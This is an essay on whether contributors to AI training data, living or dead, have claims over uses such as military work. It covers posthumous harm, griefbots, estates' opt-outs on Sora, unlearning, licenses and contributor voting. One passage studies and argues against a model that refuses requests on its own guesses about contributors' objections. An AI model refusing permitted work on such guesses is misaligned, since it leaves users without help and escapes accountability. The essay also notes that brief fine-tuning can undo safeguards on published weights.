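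1. While she is alive, she strongly wants no army to use her books.
2. After she dies, an army uses a model trained on them.
3. So it was true all along, though nobody knew it, that her wish would fail.
4. Having an important wish that will fail is bad for the person who has it.
5. So the army's use is bad for the novelist as she was when she was alive.

This does not require the army to change the past. Heathwood imagines a woman, Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette will turn out not to have been her last, but nothing will have traveled back in time to alter it. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, imagines that King Priam of Troy had died content while the Greek fleet was still at sea, before the war that destroyed his city and his family. He would have felt none of that loss, but few of us would say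 that his life had turned out well.

Joan Callahan, one of the best-known skeptics, denies that an event can harm someone without affecting her experience. She also argues that if an undertaker's carelessness harms a dead man during the man's lifetime, the undertaker seems to be to blame before he has done anything. Defenders reply that the blame can begin with the act even if the harm does not. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* objects that on Pitcher's definition a teacher could not grade students fairly without harming some of them. That may be so, but the teacher has sufficient justification, so a student who deserved to fail has no claim against her. Pitcher's argument shows at most that the novelist has an interest at stake.

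A harder objection comes from Richard Brandt, whose six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster when he turns fifty. If the son no longer wants to by then, missing the ride does not seem bad for him at all. The novelist's wish will also have ended by the time the army goes against it, so that may not be bad for her either. One reply is that the son changed his mind and she never did, but Heathwood points out that we would ignore the boy's wish even if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Perhaps the difference is that the son at fifty has new wishes, which take priority over his childhood ones, while the novelist will never have new wishes to replace her last ones.

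Suppose a writer states in her will that nobody may use her books to build anything for an army. If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, her objection counts for about as much after her death as before, and the will matters as good evidence of what she wanted. If Callahan is right, a developer that ignores the will does not wrong her. James Stacey Taylor, another skeptic, accepts that people can act wrongly in matters concerning the dead but denies that this wrongs the dead.

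The skeptics can still defend much of our ordinary practice of honoring the wishes of the dead. Partridge thought the living should respect those wishes because everyone alive benefits from being able to count on the custom. A hospital that promised a dying man it would use his scans only for cancer research should keep its promise, if only because living patients need to trust it. This reason is weaker when nobody promised anything, as with the novelist's will, though a custom of following such wills would also reassure living writers.

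Even on Pitcher's view, not every wish counts. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a journey and hoping that he recovers. If the stranger recovers years later without Parfit knowing, Parfit's life doesn't go better, because the recovery is too remote from him. The novelist's wish that armies keep away from her books is about her own work, but her wish that there be no more wars looks more like the hope for the stranger. Scarre would not draw the line there, because he thinks a woman who devotes her life to saving Venice has a worse life if the city sinks after she dies. The same might be true of a lifelong campaigner against war, whether or not she ever wrote anything.

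### The informational corpse

In *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), Öhman and Floridi proposed a way to protect the dead that relies less on their wishes. By one estimate, 1.7 million American Facebook users were dying each year, and companies had begun to sell chatbots built from dead people's data. A company that owns such data has a reason to present the version of the person that customers will pay most for. Öhman and Floridi argue that digital remains are part of what made someone a person, not just property. They call these remains an "informational corpse" and argue that companies should treat them as museums treat human remains.

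The International Council of Museums requires its members to handle human remains with respect for human dignity. A museum owes a mummy this respect even though the mummy is aware of nothing. Öhman and Floridi infer that companies may not use digital remains solely as a means to profit, even if the companies own the data and regardless of what the next of kin want. They think a company should, at a minimum, tell customers how it might display their data after they die, and that the bot it makes of them should not be radically different from the one they signed up for. The company should also bar people from uploading data that isn't their own, so that nobody can make a bot of a dead relative.

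The comparison fits a chatbot well, because a chatbot puts a particular person on show, like a skeleton in a glass case, but it fits the training of a general-purpose model less well. Someone who asks the model for a soup recipe is not looking at the novelist. A museum that treats a skeleton with dignity may also still let scientists study it and publish what they learn. Appeals to dignity have helped Indigenous peoples recover their ancestors' remains from museums, but a developer has no remains of the novelist to return.

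### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Many early chatbots of the dead, often called griefbots or deadbots, only repeated things the person had written. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes systems that produce new statements in character, may change over time, and could take part in the economy. People might create their own before they die. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) explains why new statements matter with the example of a woman who might be happy for her family to read her diary after her death, but not for an AI to use it to generate new statements in her name.

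The same work reports a proposal by Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska that nobody should create a deadbot without the person's consent while alive, or at least the next of kin's permission. This is looser than Öhman and Floridi's rule. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian who used Project December to talk with a simulation of his dead fiancée, would have broken the stricter rule but might have satisfied the looser one if her family had agreed. It is hard to say how much mourners would lose under the stricter rule. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) found no earlier research on how people respond when they actually use such systems.

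The law offers the dead little protection. Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) point out in *Dead Men Tell No Tales* that European, Californian and Brazilian privacy laws generally give rights only to the living, and that the EU's AI Act defines deepfakes as resembling "existing persons." In preliminary tests, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person, while the companion app Replika agreed. Van Kempen and colleagues want companies to delete people's data after death and remove its influence from their models. That default seems sensible for private chats but strange for books, since many authors hope to influence people long after they die.

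In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) checked the public documents of 93 systems, including griefbots, online memorials, bots of dead pets and general tools for cloning people. For 82 of them, the documents had little information about consent or authority. The number with little information about how an affected person could object was also 82. Some companies may have better procedures than they publish, but a sister who discovers that a stranger is using a bot of her dead brother has only the public documents to consult.

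### Wishes, guesses and heirs

Shi and DiFranzo argue that relatives and others with a stake should be able to ask for review, correction or removal, but should not all have an equal veto. A developer that accepts this still has to choose between the dead person's stated wishes, someone's guess about what that person would have wanted, and the wishes of the heirs or estate when these conflict.

In 2023, Dolly Parton told a newspaper, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do." Novak (2026) reports in *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop* that after she died on August 25, 2026, people posted AI videos of her arriving in heaven and singing with Elvis Presley. Her objection clearly covers imitation but not every use of her recordings, because she added that AI was probably good for scientists and medicine. Her sister Stella also complained about the "endless garbage",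 but mainly because it was hard on a grieving family. That is a living person's complaint, and it would matter even if Dolly had loved the videos.

When users of OpenAI's video app Sora made clips of the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, his daughter Zelda wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want." She was guessing, though few people were better placed to guess. Such guesses are more reliable about things the person dealt with in life, such as mockery or advertising, than about inventions they never saw.

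Heirs can also want something the dead person would have hated. In 2018 the managers of Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate let a truck maker's Super Bowl commercial use a sermon in which King had warned his congregation about advertisers and about overspending on cars. An estate usually has a legal duty to look after property for the heirs, which is different from a duty to carry on the dead person's moral views.

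American organ donation law sensibly ranks a person's own wishes above her family's. In most states, her relatives cannot donate her organs if she signed a refusal, but they may decide if she left no instructions. A company that imitates the dead could do the same. It would obey a recorded refusal even if the heirs offered to sell. If there was no refusal, it would ask the family, but give more weight to evidence of what the person wanted than to the family's own preferences.

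### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI let estates decide whether people could use its Sora app to make videos of the dead. It had launched the app on September 30, 2025, letting living users control whether others could make videos of them but allowing videos of historical figures. Within three weeks, users had made realistic clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying racist things, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. King's estate complained, and on October 16 the estate and OpenAI announced that the company had paused videos of him.

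OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likenesses. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that other estates could also ask it to stop depictions. King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness."

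Her view of the grocery store is easy to agree with, but an estate with complete control could also block a careful reconstruction of a speech for schools, or a satire about the estate itself. Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticizes OpenAI for giving estates too little protection, because it left them to search for misuse and request removal when it could have prevented the misuse. An opt-out protects a person with a well-funded estate much better than one whose only heir has never heard of the app.

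The rule let an estate ask that a dead person's likeness not appear in Sora's videos, but not that old footage or speeches be left out of the training data. An estate also did not have to show that its footage had been in that data. As with the voice actress and Scarlett Johansson, the objection depended on whom viewers would recognize.

The arrangement lasted about six months. Sora became unavailable on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company dropped the app and the underlying model while cutting side projects that needed a lot of computing. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a professional film tool, according to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026). The estates' opt-outs would survive such a deal only if the start-up agreed to honor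 them. State law protects likenesses more durably where it applies. In California, heirs control the commercial use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, whichever company makes the video.

### Henrietta Lacks's cells

Medicine has dealt for much longer with material from people who can no longer agree or refuse. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumor without her knowledge. She died that year. Her cells, called HeLa, were the first human cells to keep growing and reproducing in the laboratory, and researchers used them in work on the polio vaccine, genetic mapping and COVID-19 vaccines (Witte, 2026, *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells*). For decades her family didn't know that the cells were still alive.

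The doctors took Lacks's cells while she was alive, so if they wronged her by not asking, they wronged a living person. The puzzle about the dead concerns the seventy-five years of research since. Nobody asked her about it, and she left no objection. She might have been glad about the polio vaccine and angry that companies grew rich while some of her relatives had no health insurance, but both are guesses.

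Henrietta Lacks's estate has sued several companies for profiting from her cells. It demanded all of Novartis's net profits from them and settled in early 2026. *Henrietta Lacks*, a page by the estate's lawyers at Seeger Weiss, lists further settlements with Thermo Fisher and Viatris and a case still open against Ultragenyx. The settlement terms are confidential. Laboratories still use the cells for research despite the lawsuits. In 2013, the US National Institutes of Health gave two members of the family seats on a group that reviews requests for the cells' genetic data.

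US research rules define a human subject as a living individual, so they generally do not cover studies of a dead person's tissue. UK Biobank keeps using the data of volunteers who have lost the capacity to withdraw. Medical research has mostly continued in such cases, though Henrietta Lacks's family received money and a role in oversight. One justification is that patients would suffer if the research stopped, but a developer can seldom claim that leaving out one dead writer's books would cause similar harm.

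### An essayist who died in 1950

Suppose an essayist published 300 essays against war between 1915 and his death in 1950. A developer trains a model on them, along with trillions of words by other people, and sells the model to an army. The essayist left no instructions about machines, and he can't have had any wish about language models.

The essayist may still have had a general wish that covers AI models. If a man wants strangers kept away from his letters, publishing them on a website can defeat that wish, even if he died before anyone imagined websites. Suppose that in 1938 the essayist refused to let an army magazine reprint his work and told the editor that no soldier would ever get help from him. On Pitcher's view, the army's use of the model might defeat that wish. But he had reprints in mind and never had to consider whether a faint influence on a machine's prose would count as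 help.

Guessing what the essayist would think today is even harder. Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 for his writing against the First World War, but later supported the war against Hitler. The essayist might also have changed his mind if he had lived to see another country invaded. His eight great-grandchildren never met him, and if one is an army officer and another wants royalties, their opinions are poor evidence of his.

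Scarre thinks the fall of Troy would probably have been less bad for Priam if it had happened a hundred years later, because Priam would have cared less about so distant a future. But a poet who hopes for immortal fame may care more about being read in two thousand years than in two hundred. If that is right, a dead person's claim weakens at the rate their own concern would have. A pacifist who believes that killing is always wrong has no obvious reason to mind it less in 2026 than in 1951.

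The evidence is lost over time anyway, as letters disappear and the people who knew him die. The law uses fixed terms instead. His essays have been out of copyright since 2021 in countries that protect an author's work for 70 years after death, although in the United States an essay from 1938 could remain protected until the end of 2033. A fixed term is crude, but it prevents the dead from controlling more and more of what the living may use. Öhman and Floridi mention that dead users may outnumber living ones on Facebook before the end of the century. Unlike living objectors, the dead also cannot hear an argument, make an exception in an emergency or change their minds.

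A developer could easily leave out 300 essays, but finding out which dead authors would have objected could take a great deal of work. If the training data include a million of them and a researcher spends an hour on each, the search will take about 500 years of full-time work. AI could read the surviving letters much faster, but it would still be guessing wherever they contain nothing on the point. It seems fair to expect a developer to honor objections that it knows about or could easily look up, but not to search for unrecorded ones.

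The essayist certainly wanted to persuade people, and leaving his essays out might also defeat that wish. A student who asks the model about the case against war will get a slightly poorer answer without them. If every dead pacifist's work were left out, the loss could be serious, while the army would barely be affected. Refusing to help the army would do more for his cause, but it could leave people under attack without help because of what was written in 1938 by a man who can no longer hear their side.

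If the army instead used the model to write a recruiting essay under his name, the essay would mislead living readers. His great-grandchildren could object on that ground without settling what he would have thought of AI or whether anyone can wrong the dead.

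## How could a developer carry out an objection in practice?

Suppose the essayist's great-grandchildren persuade the developer to leave his 300 essays out of its next model. An engineer would write a program that searches the training data and deletes every copy it finds before training starts. The search takes little computing compared with the training, but it will miss some of his writing. An anthology may have reprinted an essay under a different title, and historians may have quoted long passages. The family can fairly ask the developer to look for reprints, but not to delete every book that discusses him.

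Excluding a text before training is the surest method, because a model cannot learn from a text that is not in its data. But this changes only future models, and customers may keep using the current one for years.

### Leaving out a person or a subject

Developers can also leave out a whole subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch after filtering out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version, in which a small model checked the flagged documents, used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

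The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject but did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. They could still use such information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

This filter deleted documents by subject, regardless of author, and had to delete about one in twelve to remove a single field of knowledge. The novelist's books make up about one part in 11.5 million of her developer's corpus. Even a filter on military subjects might not stop the use she hates. A model trained on no military history could still plan an army's supplies if it knew about trucks, fuel and arithmetic, which it would also need to know about to be useful to a supermarket.

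### Making a trained model forget

If the developer has already trained the model, it can train a new one without the disputed work, at full cost, or try to make the existing model unlearn the work. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, flips the sign in the training step. It replaces the weights *w* with *w* + η∇*L*(*w*, *x*), where η is the step size and *L* is the model's error on a passage *x*, so the error rises instead of falling. Repeating this step makes the model predict the passage badly, but it does not retrace the original training steps. Engineers usually train on other text at the same time to protect the model's other abilities.

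Early tests of unlearning methods went badly. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that, for every method tested on knowledge from the main stage of training, researchers could recover at least 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a test that recovered 54% and concludes that current methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

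Recent results vary more. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Between 0% and 96% of the forgotten knowledge came back, depending on the method, the model and the test. In one set of tests on the smallest model, the method with the highest forgetting score, 93%, halved the model's score on reasoning problems. Another method kept 99% of the reasoning score but left much of the knowledge in place.

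Private details can be recovered too. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that a model had supposedly forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) investigates how harmless further training can bring forgotten content back. The problem may be solvable, since *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a newer method that withstood such training on models of 3 to 9 billion weights. For now, a developer that tells a contributor it has erased her work probably cannot prove it.

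These tests mostly check whether a model retains a particular fact. That matters a great deal if the fact is someone's address, but much less to the novelist. A model has unlearned her books when it behaves as it would have without training on them, and the army's model nearly does so already, apart from any passages it memorized. Unlearning also would not change the fact that the developer used her books to build the model.

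Unlearning is also a clumsy way to remove one person's contribution. To make a model forget the plot of her siege novel, engineers would also have to suppress what reviewers and fans wrote about it. Even contributors who organize have trouble removing their work. Members of TRANSFER, an artists' data trust, can withdraw work from its archive but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a trained model (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, 2026).

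### Estimating whose work mattered

Before removing a contributor's work, a developer might want to know how much it affected the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if the developer removed a training example or made it count for more or less.

The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the example, which would be absurdly expensive for millions of writers. Influence functions are a common shortcut. Suppose the developer trained on *N* examples, and *f* is a number that describes an output, such as the probability of a certain sentence. Removing example *z* changes *f* by roughly

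(1/*N*) ∇*f*(*w*) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*w*, *z*).

Here *H* is a table of how the slope of the average error changes as the weights change. The part after the dot, divided by *N*, estimates how far the weights would move without *z*, and ∇*f* converts that movement into a change in the output. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 7 billion × 7 billion entries, so engineers have to approximate it.

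Even approximations can require too much computation. For every question a user asks, many need a backward pass through the network, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) calls this prohibitive for large generative models and proposes a method that needs only two ordinary runs of the model per question.

The estimates can also be inaccurate. Researchers can check them by retraining models on random parts of the data and comparing the outputs. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent work on language models has found that the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when engineers actually remove or reweight the examples. Repetition in the data makes attribution even less reliable, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* explains. For example, if a hundred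 books describe how sieges end, no single book has much effect on what the model learns about it.

Attribution does not stop any use by itself. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive value is explanation. It could help a developer divide royalties. It might also show that forty labelers had supplied most of the examples behind a model's skill at reading drone footage, so their refusal could substantially affect the next version. The novelist's estimated influence would probably be too small to distinguish from error.

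### Models with removable parts

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping different owners' data apart from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. In their scheme, the owner of another collection, such as a news archive, takes a copy of this model and trains an additional part, called an expert, on its own data. The public model stays frozen meanwhile. When the developer joins the experts together, a component called the router chooses which of them to use for each token *x* and how much each counts. If *Mᵢ*(*x*) is the result from expert *i* and *pᵢ* is its share, the combined result is

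*p*₁*M*₁(*x*) + *p*₂*M*₂(*x*) + …,

added up over the chosen experts. The archive's articles affected only the archive's expert and its entry in the router, so deleting those two things removes the articles' influence completely.

The researchers simulated seven data owners. Adding their experts raised the model's average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When the researchers switched off the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. In one setup, the combined model took 2.5 times as much computing to run as an ordinary one.

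With a model like this, a developer could give a hospital every expert and give the army only those whose owners accept military use, without training a second model. But the method works for large collections and not for individuals, because each expert in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens and the novelist wrote only 1.3 million. It would take about 38,000 writers as productive as she is to supply enough text for one expert. A large publisher might have that much text, but its authors would have to agree on whether to allow military use.

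Removal may also be less complete after the later training that shapes a model's behavior. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that keeping the shared layers frozen does not work at that stage, so its method lets each expert's training change those layers and then averages the resulting versions. Deleting an expert would leave a trace of its data in the average, unless the developer recalculated the average without that expert's version.

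Engineers can also divide a model by ability. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explores moving hazardous knowledge into "experts", parts of the model that a developer can cut out. Cutting them out would remove the ability regardless of who supplied the data.

### Clean hands or an end to the use

If the novelist doesn't want her work to contribute to the army's model, she should ask the developer to leave her books out of the training data, though the model would work about as well without them. To stop the army from using the model to plan military operations, she needs a rule against that use. Such a rule would work no matter whose writing was in the data.

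If an author objects to her books helping an army, a developer could leave them out of the training data or bar armies from using the model. A ban that worked perfectly would keep her books from helping an army for as long as it lasted. Leaving the books out would also protect her if the developer later dropped the ban, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons, because her books would not be in the model.

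Excluding a narrator's audiobooks from training does little to protect her voice, because some systems let a user clone it from a short recording. She needs a rule against unauthorized imitation. A debater who objects to a political campaign using the model could keep her comments out of a collection meant to teach persuasion, but stopping the model from writing that campaign's speeches would require a rule that applied to only one side.

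Developers can set rules for a model's behavior and carry them out through later training, filters and their choice of customers. This costs far less than retraining from scratch, but it also frustrates people with good reasons to ask, such as a historian trying to work out how an army fed itself in 1812.

They are also much weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo existing safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can also leave out the developer's filters.

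### Licenses that restrict use

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still use a license to forbid certain uses while letting people download and adapt the model. The best-known licenses of this kind, from the Responsible AI Licenses initiative, require anyone who modifies or repackages the model to keep the same restrictions.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, where developers share them. Almost 650,000 had a license, and about 12% of those used one with restrictions of this kind. Their online tool for writing such licenses automatically includes ten clauses, among them a ban on use "for weaponry or warfare" and a ban on synthesizing a person's voice or appearance without informed consent. The standard text therefore includes the pacifist's and the narrator's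 objections, but not the debater's, because the mandatory clause on disinformation covers false or misleading claims, and a campaign can argue for executions without making any.

These licenses bind the people who accept them when they obtain the model. The developer chooses the terms and would normally be the one to enforce them, so the novelist could not sue an army that broke the ban on warfare. The developer can also leave the ban out of the license for its next model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released its later R1 model without them.

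Conditions on the use of data can sometimes also apply to models trained on it. McDuff and colleagues describe how Dolma, a collection of training text, first came with a license that restricted its use. Its publisher later switched to a looser license, which allowed the publisher to release models trained on Dolma without those restrictions.

Enforcement is the greatest weakness of these licenses. McDuff and colleagues found tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" and noted that nobody had tested the clauses in court. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses from datasets to models to some 140,000 software projects. When programmers built applications on models, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones 35.5% of the time. They kept licenses with AI-specific restrictions only 0.4% of the time.

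Those figures show that the conditions disappear from the paperwork, not that anyone built a weapon. But someone who downloads the application might never learn that the model's developer forbade military use.

A contract with one customer is easier to enforce, at least when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can cut off the customer's access. But it binds only the customer who signs it, and a powerful customer may refuse the terms, as the US Defense Department did when Anthropic insisted on two limits.

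### Signals from contributors

Contributors can attach requests to their own work, though they cannot write a developer's licenses. In *Introducing CC Signals* (2025), Creative Commons proposed labels that people could use to tell AI developers how they want their work treated. Creative Commons is the nonprofit behind the licenses that many authors and photographers use to share work freely. Authors could use its four original signals to ask for credit, for payment or help in kind, for support for the wider community, or for the resulting model to be open. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an author could attach up to two of them to a file. None of the signals covered war, politics or imitation, so the pacifist could have asked for credit in the army's model but could not have asked to be left out of it.

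Perry and colleagues observe that a signal binds only those who choose to honor it. Many people Creative Commons consulted made the same complaint, and its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts that signals without enforcement are not enough. The update also explains that the organization's ordinary licenses cannot be used instead, because they cover only copyright and related rights, and an author who added "no military use" could no longer present the work as CC-licensed.

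Creative Commons has since set out a more ambitious plan in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026). Libraries, archives and other holders of large collections could set legally enforceable conditions for AI developers who want access. These conditions would bind a developer that accepted them, but the institution would choose them, not the authors whose work it holds. Creative Commons is preparing a test version of its first legal tool for early 2027.

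Technical standards will not make preferences binding either. The IETF, which sets standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI, but it does not plan to create a way to enforce them. It has also struggled to agree on the vocabulary. Keller and Thomson (2026) warn that their August draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* does not reflect a consensus.

### A published rule or the model's own guess

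A developer could train the model to work out what its contributors would want, and to refuse whenever enough of them would object. This could help in cases that written rules don't cover, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people might predict their opinions fairly well.

But if the model estimated contributors' objections for each request, nobody could predict what it would refuse. It might give an army medic a schedule for moving blood and fuel to a field hospital on Monday, then refuse a colleague's slightly reworded request on Tuesday because this time it estimates that too many contributors are pacifists. A model can also misapply a published rule, but then the user can compare the refusal with the rule and show that it was a mistake.

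People could also manipulate a model's guesses about what contributors object to, because the model cannot check who wrote a web page or whether the author meant it. A company could fill the web with pages by invented writers who object to helping its competitors, and a government could do the same with objections to helping its critics. Even sincere objections would be a poor sample, because people who write about war online, for example, are not typical of everyone whose recipes, photographs and ratings trained the model.

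It is also hard to hold anyone responsible when a model refuses based on a guess. The contributors did not ask for the refusal, and the developer can say it did not make that decision. If the model wrongly counted a Ukrainian among the objectors, she would never find out and could not correct the error. OpenAI had stated its rule against imitating living artists, so critics could at least point out that it did not cover studios.

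A model still needs judgment in cases that no rule covers. If someone asks in some new way for help with a massacre, it should refuse because of the people who would die, without needing to guess what any contributor thinks. If contributors' objections should change what a model does, the developer ought to make that decision itself and publish it, so that contributors, customers and the people affected can dispute it.

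| Method | Objection it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion before training | "Leave my work out." | Changes only future models |
| Unlearning | "Stop repeating my words or private details." | Forgotten knowledge often returns |
| Data attribution | None by itself, though it can help show whose work mattered | Costly and unreliable on large models |
| Removable parts | "Leave our work out for this customer." | Needs a large collection |
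| Published rule of behavior | "Don't do this for anyone," or "Don't imitate me." | The developer can drop it |
| Contract or use-restricting license | "Don't let customers do this." | Hard to enforce once others have copies |
| Preference signal | "Please use my work only on these terms." | Binds only developers who choose to honor it |

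## Who would decide when contributors disagree?

A developer that publishes a rule on military work, persuasion or imitation has to decide whose objections to follow. The pacifist novelist wants the developer to refuse military customers, while the Ukrainian player who filmed her city's statues wants it to supply her country's army. If contributors' best claim is to fair terms for a joint product, they would have to decide those terms together, and some would not get the terms they want.

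### Vetoes, majorities and two-thirds rules

Individual vetoes would leave a model unable to argue for almost anything, and they can block a single use even in a fairly small group. Suppose 10,000 people supplied a dataset and each has a 0.1% chance of objecting to a proposed use. If their opinions are independent, the chance that nobody objects is

(1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.005%. Even with 700 contributors, somebody would object about half the time. Real opinions aren't independent, since friends and colleagues tend to agree, but one determined objector is enough. A contributor with a veto could also threaten to use it unless the developer paid her, and nobody could tell her from a sincere objector.

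On controversial uses, far more than one person in a thousand objects. In the 2014 biobank survey, only 56.5% were willing to donate tissue that might go into research on bioweapons vaccines. If five people picked at random from that survey all had to agree, they would do so about 6% of the time. The result in a larger group depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Stem cells (70.1% willing) | Bioweapons vaccines (56.5%) | Abortion methods (49.5%) |
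|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may veto | No | No | No |
| A simple majority must approve | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds must approve | Yes | No | No |
| Two-thirds must object to stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rules have the same threshold but produce opposite results on bioweapons and abortion, because neither side has two-thirds. So whoever writes the rule can settle many disputes before anyone votes. It seems fair to require a large majority to approve a use contributors had no reason to expect when they supplied their data, and a large majority to stop one they knew about.

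These figures are only an illustration, because respondents were deciding about their own tissue and not everyone's. The abortion figure is also so close to half that another sample could easily have had the opposite majority.

Turnout can also reverse a result. Among 10,000 donors with the survey's opinions on bioweapons, 5,650 would accept the research and 4,350 would refuse. If 5% of the accepters and 10% of the objectors voted, the objectors would win by about 435 votes to 283.

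A group can vote on what it will do and still let outvoted members sit out. If a choir votes to sing at an arms fair, a pacifist singer can stay home. A developer could likewise leave outvoted contributors' work out of the training data for its next model.

### Contributors, citizens and the people affected

Anyone who proposes that contributors vote on a model's uses has to explain why they should decide, rather than citizens, users or the people affected. Contributors can argue that people who help make something may set conditions on their help. But that argument gives them authority only over the terms on which they supply their work, not over what everyone else may do.

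Citizens can settle such disagreements through legislation, within constitutional limits. A legislature can ban a type of autonomous weapon regardless of whose data trained it, even if some of those people would have been glad to help. Voters who lose still have to obey the law, but they can campaign to change it and go to court if it violates their rights. Contributors to a web corpus have no comparable shared institutions for this.

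Many political philosophers think that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. That principle favors the family living under a drone's flight path, the patient whose treatment a model recommends and the worker it monitors. Most contributors are no more affected than anyone else. Users are affected, but those who dislike one model's rules can often switch to another. A contributor can't withdraw her work from a trained model, so she needs a formal say more than a user does.

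A developer could give each group a share of the vote. For most decisions, the bylaws of Artisans Cooperative, a marketplace for handmade goods, give makers 44% of the vote, and supporters and workers 28% each. If each class votes as a block, the makers need the support of one other class to win, whereas a 51% share would let them win alone. For an AI model, the classes might be contributors, users and representatives of the people affected, but somebody would first have to choose the percentages, and contributors have no special authority to do that.

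Weighting votes by the amount of data each person supplied would give prolific writers too much power, though it may look fair because shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. A man who has written five million words on internet forums would have 20,000 times as many votes as a nurse who once wrote a 250-word review. English speakers would have far too much influence, because roughly half of all websites are in English, though fewer than one person in five speaks it. Companies that fill the web with advertising copy would also get many votes. A bystander in somebody else's photograph would have no votes, and neither would most people in a village that a drone might attack.

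A project called User Cooperative avoids this problem by separating money from votes. Its founder describes the plan in a case study that appears in Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*. The cooperative is developing a web browser whose users will own it, and will share out its yearly profit by use:

member's dividend = profit × (member's clicks ÷ all members' clicks).

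If the profit were $10 million and a member had made 2,000 of the 4 billion clicks, she would receive $5. But every member has one vote on questions such as the privacy policy or a sale of the company. Contributors to a model could use the same system, with pay based on contribution and one vote each. A prolific writer may deserve more money than the nurse, but her conscience doesn't count for more.

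### Trustees for tissue and data

People who don't want to vote on every use can appoint someone to look after their interests. In a trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary. David and Richard Winickoff proposed in 2003 that charitable trusts should run biobanks. In *Towards a Social Contract for Genomics* (2005), David Winickoff and Neumann worked out how such a trust would operate.

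Each donor would sign an agreement giving a nonprofit foundation legal title to her sample for a stated charitable purpose. The trustees would have a legal duty to serve that purpose, and could not personally profit from the samples or make deals that conflicted with their duty. Before a researcher could use any samples, two committees would have to approve the project. An ethics committee, ideally about half donors, would review the science and the ethics. Donors would periodically elect representatives to the second committee, with proxy voting as in elections for a company's board. Either committee could block a project by majority vote.

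A donor who disagreed with both committees could still keep her own sample out of a project. The foundation would announce each approved project by newsletter, mail and website, and donors would have a short period to opt out before the work began. They could not leave a study already under way, but they could withdraw from all future research at any time. They could also leave instructions for the use of their samples after they died. A company that received samples for one project could not use them for another without new approval.

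Under this arrangement, UK Biobank's volunteers would have heard about the insurers' projects before they started, and their representatives could have refused them. But a small committee might not reflect its donors' views. If nine members were drawn at random from people with the survey's opinions on bioweapons, a majority of the committee would reject the research about one time in three, even though most donors would accept it.

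Boggio (2005), in *Charitable Trusts and Human Research Genetic Databases*, saw a conflict in the original proposal, which made the general public the beneficiary but gave donors an absolute right to withdraw. If a donor with very unusual genes withdrew, the trustees would have to let her, even though the public would lose out. But a charity can serve the public within limits. A museum, for example, must return a borrowed painting when the loan ends, even if many visitors want it to stay.

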